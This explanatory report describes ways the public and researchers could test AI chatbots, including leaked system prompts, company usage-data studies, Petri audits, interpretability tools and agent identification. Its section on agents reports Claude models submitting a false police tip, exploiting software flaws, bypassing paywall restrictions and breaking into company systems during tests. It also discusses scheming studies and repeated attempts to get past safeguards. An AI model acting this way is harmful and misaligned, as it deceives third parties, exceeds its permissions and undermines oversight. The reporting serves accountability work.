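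The most common problems concerned users' choices. Many were instructions for coding assistants and agents to carry out planned actions without asking first, which some programmers would want. The experts set aside another 29 passages as borderline, including one that told a chatbot never to suggest ending the conversation.

The average number of protective instructions in prompts rose from 15.0 to 38.4 between 2024 and 2025, and Lin and colleagues conclude from this that prompts are becoming more protective. The increase came from longer prompts rather than a greater emphasis on protection. Prompts grew from about 9,000 characters to more than 30,000, while the number of protective instructions per 1,000 characters fell from about 1.7 to less than 1.3.

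The comparison between companies also needs care. Anthropic ranked first, with an average of 62.3 protective instructions per product and almost no problematic ones. But its prompts can be very long, which may raise the count, and an Anthropic model proposed the labels, which may bias them. Human reviewers reduce the risk of bias but don't remove it, since people tend to accept suggestions. The method also ignores instructions that define a product's basic function, so it could miss a product whose main purpose is harmful.

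A leaked prompt may be out of date or made up by the chatbot. The people who run the collections try to catch made-up prompts by extracting a prompt several times in separate conversations. Lin and colleagues found a prompt in a second collection for 50 of the 88 products. Only 22 of these pairs overlapped by more than 70%, partly because companies had changed their prompts between leaks.

Even a genuine system prompt shows only what a company asked the model to do, which may differ from what the model does. A lay tester can use the prompt to get ideas for tests. For example, if it says an app's chatbot must never end a conversation, the tester could say goodbye in 30 new conversations and count how often the chatbot tries to keep the tester talking.

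Anthropic has published the main system prompts for its Claude apps since 2024, and xAI put some of those for its chatbot Grok online in 2025. Lin and colleagues accept that other companies may have good reasons to keep theirs secret, and suggest that independent auditors review those prompts in confidence and award a public certificate. This could reassure users, but it wouldn't give testers ideas for what to test.

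### Asking questions of a company's own records

A published prompt can't show how often a failure happens in real use. CDT (2024), an American digital-rights organisation, complained that AI companies gave outsiders no information about how people used their products. In 2026, Anthropic let three research groups use its records of Claude conversations to study their own questions. Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

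The groups used Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, a tool that Anthropic's own staff use to study conversations without reading them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. The researchers write questions to ask about each conversation, such as what task the user is working on.
2. They try the questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they can check the answers by reading the originals.
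3. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams review the final questions.
4. Claude answers every question for each of about 250,000 conversations. The tool counts the multiple-choice answers. It sorts open-ended answers into groups, and Claude writes a description of each group.
5. The tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, and Anthropic's staff read the remaining descriptions.
6. The researchers receive the descriptions and counts, but never see a conversation.

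The partnerships began in February 2026, and the conversations came from April and May. The samples excluded business customers. When Anthropic published its account of the pilot, only the Stanford group had finished its write-up.

| Group | Conversations | Early result | Share of reviewed conversations in groups Anthropic redacted or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and Language Technologies Lab, Stanford | Claude.ai | In over half, people gave Claude tasks that affect others or are hard to undo | 4.28% |
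| Human Information Processing Lab, Oxford | Claude.ai | When Claude was warm, users tended to be more positive | 3.85% |
| METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models | Claude Code, a programming tool | Newer models seem to save users more time | 2.96% |

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a Stanford study, used 17 questions to analyze 249,834 conversations. It found that people usually directed the work themselves, which a test of isolated prompts would be unlikely to reveal.

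The other two results are preliminary and harder to interpret. In the Oxford study, Claude's warmth may have cheered people up, or cheerful people may have drawn warmer replies. The same model also judged both sides of each conversation. METR relied on Claude's estimates of how long tasks would have taken without AI. These correlated with actual completion times from an earlier study, but estimates that were always double the true times would correlate just as well.

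Anthropic could review the work only for users' privacy, information that would help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic withheld some descriptions of how people had got around its safeguards, and gave the researchers a reason each time. But Anthropic also chose partners it already knew, paid for the analysis, and made the final decision about what to share. The researchers controlled the questions and conclusions, but couldn't independently check the answers.

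That is a serious limitation because small changes in wording can produce misleading results. If a question asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in nearly all of them. It also tends to exaggerate minor problems, so it may describe agreeing with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford results because it suspected that bad phrasing had made the answers misleading.

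Anthropic's staff normally revise such questions many times over several weeks. The partners couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Practising on WildChat helped less than they had hoped. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), WildChat's conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and mostly involve GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also include more casual and creative writing than Claude's, so some questions worked well on WildChat and then failed on the real data.

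### What community groups would need from such a programme

A tenants' association that wanted to know how often Claude gave renters outdated law might have few conversations to study. If one conversation in 5,000 concerned eviction in England, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 50 of these, and if 35% of them had the mistake, that would be only 17 or 18 conversations. The tool might drop such a small group to protect privacy. Worse, if Claude had learned the old law, it could mark the wrong answers as correct.

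A version that community groups could use would therefore need:

- Staff who help turn a complaint into a question with fixed answers, including "none of these".
- A way to supply the correct answer, such as the date when the eviction law changed.
- A practice set from the group's own field. A few hundred conversations donated by renters would be more useful than WildChat.
- A search for relevant conversations before the analysis. *Who's in Charge?* used a quick filter to pick out 110,233 of almost 1.5 million conversations for closer study.
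- An independent panel to choose which groups get a turn, and a public list of the questions that the company refused.

The practice set matters because a small error rate can badly distort the count of a rare failure. Suppose 1% of housing answers contain the mistake. An AI that catches 95% of mistakes but also flags 2% of correct answers would flag 95 real mistakes and 198 correct answers in every 10,000. The association would publish a failure rate of 2.9%, nearly three times the true one. Members could find the false flags by reading the donated conversations and correct for them before publishing.

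Such a programme would also be expensive. Anthropic found the pilot slow and resource-intensive even with three experienced partners, and hasn't yet decided how far it can expand the work. Community groups would need more help with wording and probably more attempts. If ten tenants' associations agreed on one question and repeated it every six months, that would cost less than ten separate studies.

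### Collections of public conversations

Outsiders can avoid depending on a company for data by collecting conversations from users. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, a public platform that combines seven existing datasets collected with users' consent. Researchers from MIT, Stanford and elsewhere built it because nobody could check the usage reports that AI companies publish.

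The AI Observatory contains 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 people and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. It can show how use differs between products, which a single company's report can't. But it averages only about 470 conversations per model, spread over 2023 to 2025, so a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would probably not appear for a given model.

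Larger collections exist, each with its own bias. *ShareChat* (2025) presents conversations that users of five platforms had made public through share links. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses ChatGPT and Gemini conversation histories that a market research company paid Americans to hand over.

| Collection | Size | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 1,039,785 conversations | People who found a public chatbot service and agreed to the release |
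| ShareChat | 142,808 conversations | People who chose to share a link |
| Paid panel | About 395,000 conversations from 2,626 people | Americans who accepted payment |
| AI Observatory | 24,521 conversations | People in seven earlier datasets |

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which used three public collections of AI conversations, warns that none is a random sample of AI use. People who share a link may do so because the answer was funny, useful or shocking. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the conversations and votes that the French comparison site of the same name collects from visitors and publishes under an open licence. These visitors came to compare models, so their conversations aren't a random sample either.

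Collections of real conversations can prove that a failure occurs. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) searched share links and screenshots for signs of models secretly pursuing goals of their own. The researchers trust the links more because users can't edit a conversation on the company's own page but can easily fake a screenshot. But a link may leave out personal instructions or memories that influenced the answer. Dai adds that chat records don't show why somebody asked a question or what they did with the answer.

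Sharing conversations can also expose people by accident. The AI Incident Database lists a case in which search engines indexed more than 100,000 chatbot conversations that users had shared through links. People who send a link to one friend may not expect strangers to find it. A group collecting conversations should tell contributors exactly who will see them.

### Turning a suspicion into hundreds of tests

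The shopping chatbot study showed that AI assistants can suggest prompts to people who don't know where to start. Petri, an open-source program that Anthropic released in October 2025, holds the test conversations itself.

With Anthropic's Petri, the tester describes a situation in ordinary language. A tenant, for example, could write, "Pose as a private renter in Leeds who is behind on rent. Mention that the landlord wants you out, and see whether the assistant warns you about a no-fault notice." One AI model, the auditor, plays the renter and adapts its messages to the replies. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something different. A second model, the judge, reads the finished conversations and scores them for problems such as deception or flattery. Anthropic first demonstrated Petri with 111 such descriptions on 14 models.

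Describing a test takes no technical skill, but running it does. Testers have to install the software, use a command line, set up accounts with the AI companies and pay for every message. They also test the model through an API, usually without the instructions the app gives it. A website could hide most of these steps and show the cost before each test.

People could still draw wrong conclusions with an easier interface. In an early trial, Anthropic gave models invented evidence of wrongdoing at a company to see whether they would report it. Some tried to report plainly harmless things, such as putting sugar in sweets. Somebody who looked only at the reporting rate might have concluded that the models had strong principles, but the conversations showed that they were partly reacting to the scenario's resemblance to a familiar whistleblowing story.

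The auditor may also drift from the original suspicion, or invent details so unlikely that the model detects the test. Petri's AI judge, like Weval's, needs checking by hand. If it flags 12 of 100 conversations, the tenant should read all 12, and at least 20 of the others to check for any it missed. An interface for the public should show the conversation before the AI's verdict.

### Looking inside a model

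Neuronpedia is a free website for exploring what happens inside a model while it processes text. Researchers use mathematical methods to break the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that tend to appear with a particular kind of content. One feature might be active when a text mentions a legal deadline, and another when it contains an apology.

A visitor can choose a model, type a sentence and see which features are active on each word. Clicking a feature shows a short label and the texts that activate it most. For some models, visitors can also turn a feature up or down and compare the new answer with the model's usual one.

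None of this requires programming, but the results are easy to misread. A language model usually writes the labels from a small number of examples. If the tenant's question activated a feature labelled "deception", the feature might be responding to any text about dishonest landlords, not to the chatbot lying. To check, the tenant could write ten honest sentences about cheating and ten false ones that don't mention it, and see which set activates the feature more.

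Turning a feature up gives better evidence that it affects the answer, but a large change can make the model produce nonsense, and several features may affect the same behaviour. Failing to find a feature also proves little, because the methods capture only part of a model's activity.

Neuronpedia needs access to a model's weights, which is the biggest obstacle for public testing. It therefore mainly covers models whose weights anyone can download, such as Google's Gemma family, rather than the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A finding about Gemma can suggest a question to ask ChatGPT, but it can't show what happens inside ChatGPT. A company could offer a similar page for its own model, though it would have to decide which features are safe to show.

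### People affected by agents they don't use

Every interface so far assumes that the tester can use the system, or at least read conversations with it. An AI agent can also affect people who have never opened the app and don't know that an agent is involved.

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model claimed to have seen somebody who matched the description near the street named on the page. Anthropic had told it to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

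ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive. The instructions didn't forbid submitting a form. The website's records show that the tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to detectives, though the police didn't explain why.

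Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) confirms that the police had known nothing about it until Anthropic contacted them.

The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around restrictions to reach data behind a fee. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so the public can't check most of the cases. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed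 Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Affected organisations may not notice even a break-in. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three companies' systems during security tests. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three hadn't noticed. A process that relied on victims' complaints would have missed most of these cases.

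Agent identification could help by letting a website verify which company's agent sent a request. The developer publishes a digital key, and its agent signs every request with a matching secret key. The website checks the signature against the published key, much as a browser checks that it has reached a bank's real website. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests this way since 2025. To make the signature useful to victims, the developer would add a number identifying the run and an address for complaints.

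With such a signature, the police website could have rejected the form automatically or put it in a separate folder for tips from AI agents. An employee who found the tip could have sent the run number to Anthropic, which could have looked up the log, stopped similar tests and searched for other websites that the agent had visited. But the signature would have helped only if the site had checked it instead of storing the tip with the rest of its spam.

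A contact route needs somebody on duty who can stop an agent, and a deadline for replying. It should accept complaints without a run number, because most people don't know how to read a website's records. Developers could also let website owners look up whether an agent has visited their site, just as drivers can check whether anyone has searched for their number plate. Owners would first have to prove that they control the site, so that strangers couldn't use the service to spy on others.

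Complaints would be much easier to investigate if agents kept complete logs. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) listed activity logs as a source of information that governments could use. Logs also let researchers test explanations of a model's behavior. After one of the security incidents, Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it wasn't in a simulation, but the model still took offensive actions. Anthropic published the transcript so that others could continue the analysis.

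Identification won't reveal every agent, because criminals won't label theirs and an agent that controls an ordinary browser on someone's laptop can look like a person. A website might also block every agent, including one that helps a blind customer fill in forms. The signature should name the developer and the run but not the user, whose identity the developer would reveal only through a legal process. People who receive a phone call or email from an agent have no website records to check, so the call or email itself would need to include the same information.

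### Objections to wider access

A button that repeats a question 50 times would also help people who want to get round a chatbot's safeguards. If a trick works once in 100 attempts, 50 attempts give it a 39% chance of working at least once. Skilled attackers already automate this, but the button would make it available to everyone. Companies could keep their normal safeguards on, set a daily limit and withhold the button for dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. People could still test answers about eviction law, prices and medical advice.

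Privacy is a stronger reason to restrict usage records, though the pilot's results are encouraging. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the published results. They couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source tool. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, which will protect users better but hide more of the rare topics that small communities care about. Donated conversations may be the only way to study those topics.

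The cost of public testing depends on the kind of access. Showing a version code is cheap. If an answer costs one cent, a 50-question test costs 50 cents and a million tests a month would cost $500,000, so a company could reasonably limit free tests. Studies of usage records cost far more per question because lawyers, privacy staff and researchers have to check them.

Trade secrets justify less secrecy than companies might like. A system prompt can contain business ideas or clues for attackers, but many system prompts are already in public collections. A company could black out a sensitive passage and say what kind of instruction it had removed, and an independent auditor could check the description. Similarly, an app can show which model answered without revealing how the router chose it.

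It is harder to keep the company from controlling the questions, because only the company holds the records. An outside panel could approve questions and publish any refusals, and auditors could rerun a sample of the analyses. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, whose independence is also in doubt. An evaluator who needs the company's permission for the next study has a reason to soften criticism in the current one. Public funding and a fixed right of access would reduce that pressure.

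### Three tiers of access

These risks vary with the kind of access, so companies don't need to choose between opening everything and opening nothing. One possible arrangement has three tiers:

| Who | What they could use | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, including people who don't use the product | System prompts, version and model names, blank sessions, a limited repeat button, logs of their own agents, and a contact route for complaints about other people's | An ordinary account for testing; none for complaints |
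| Community groups, such as tenants' associations, unions and patients' charities | Larger batches of tests with the app's real settings, older model versions for six months, and counts from usage records | A named contact, a published question and help from trained staff |
| Vetted researchers | More detailed usage data on the company's servers, internal features, and models with some safeguards switched off | Secure handling, disclosure of funding, and a review of risks to users and the public |

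A group in the middle tier should need a question that other people can understand and a plan for checking the answers, but not a university partner, which is often a practical requirement for access to platform data under the Digital Services Act. If its tests revealed something dangerous, such as a way to extract other users' data, the group could pass the case to a vetted researcher and keep the right to publish the rest of its findings.

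The company would also have to promise not to close people's accounts for using these tools as intended, since a tester who presses the repeat button 20 times in an evening may look like an automated attack. With the first tier's version code and repeat button, the tenant in Leeds would need a few minutes, instead of another evening of typing, to test the eviction question again after an update.
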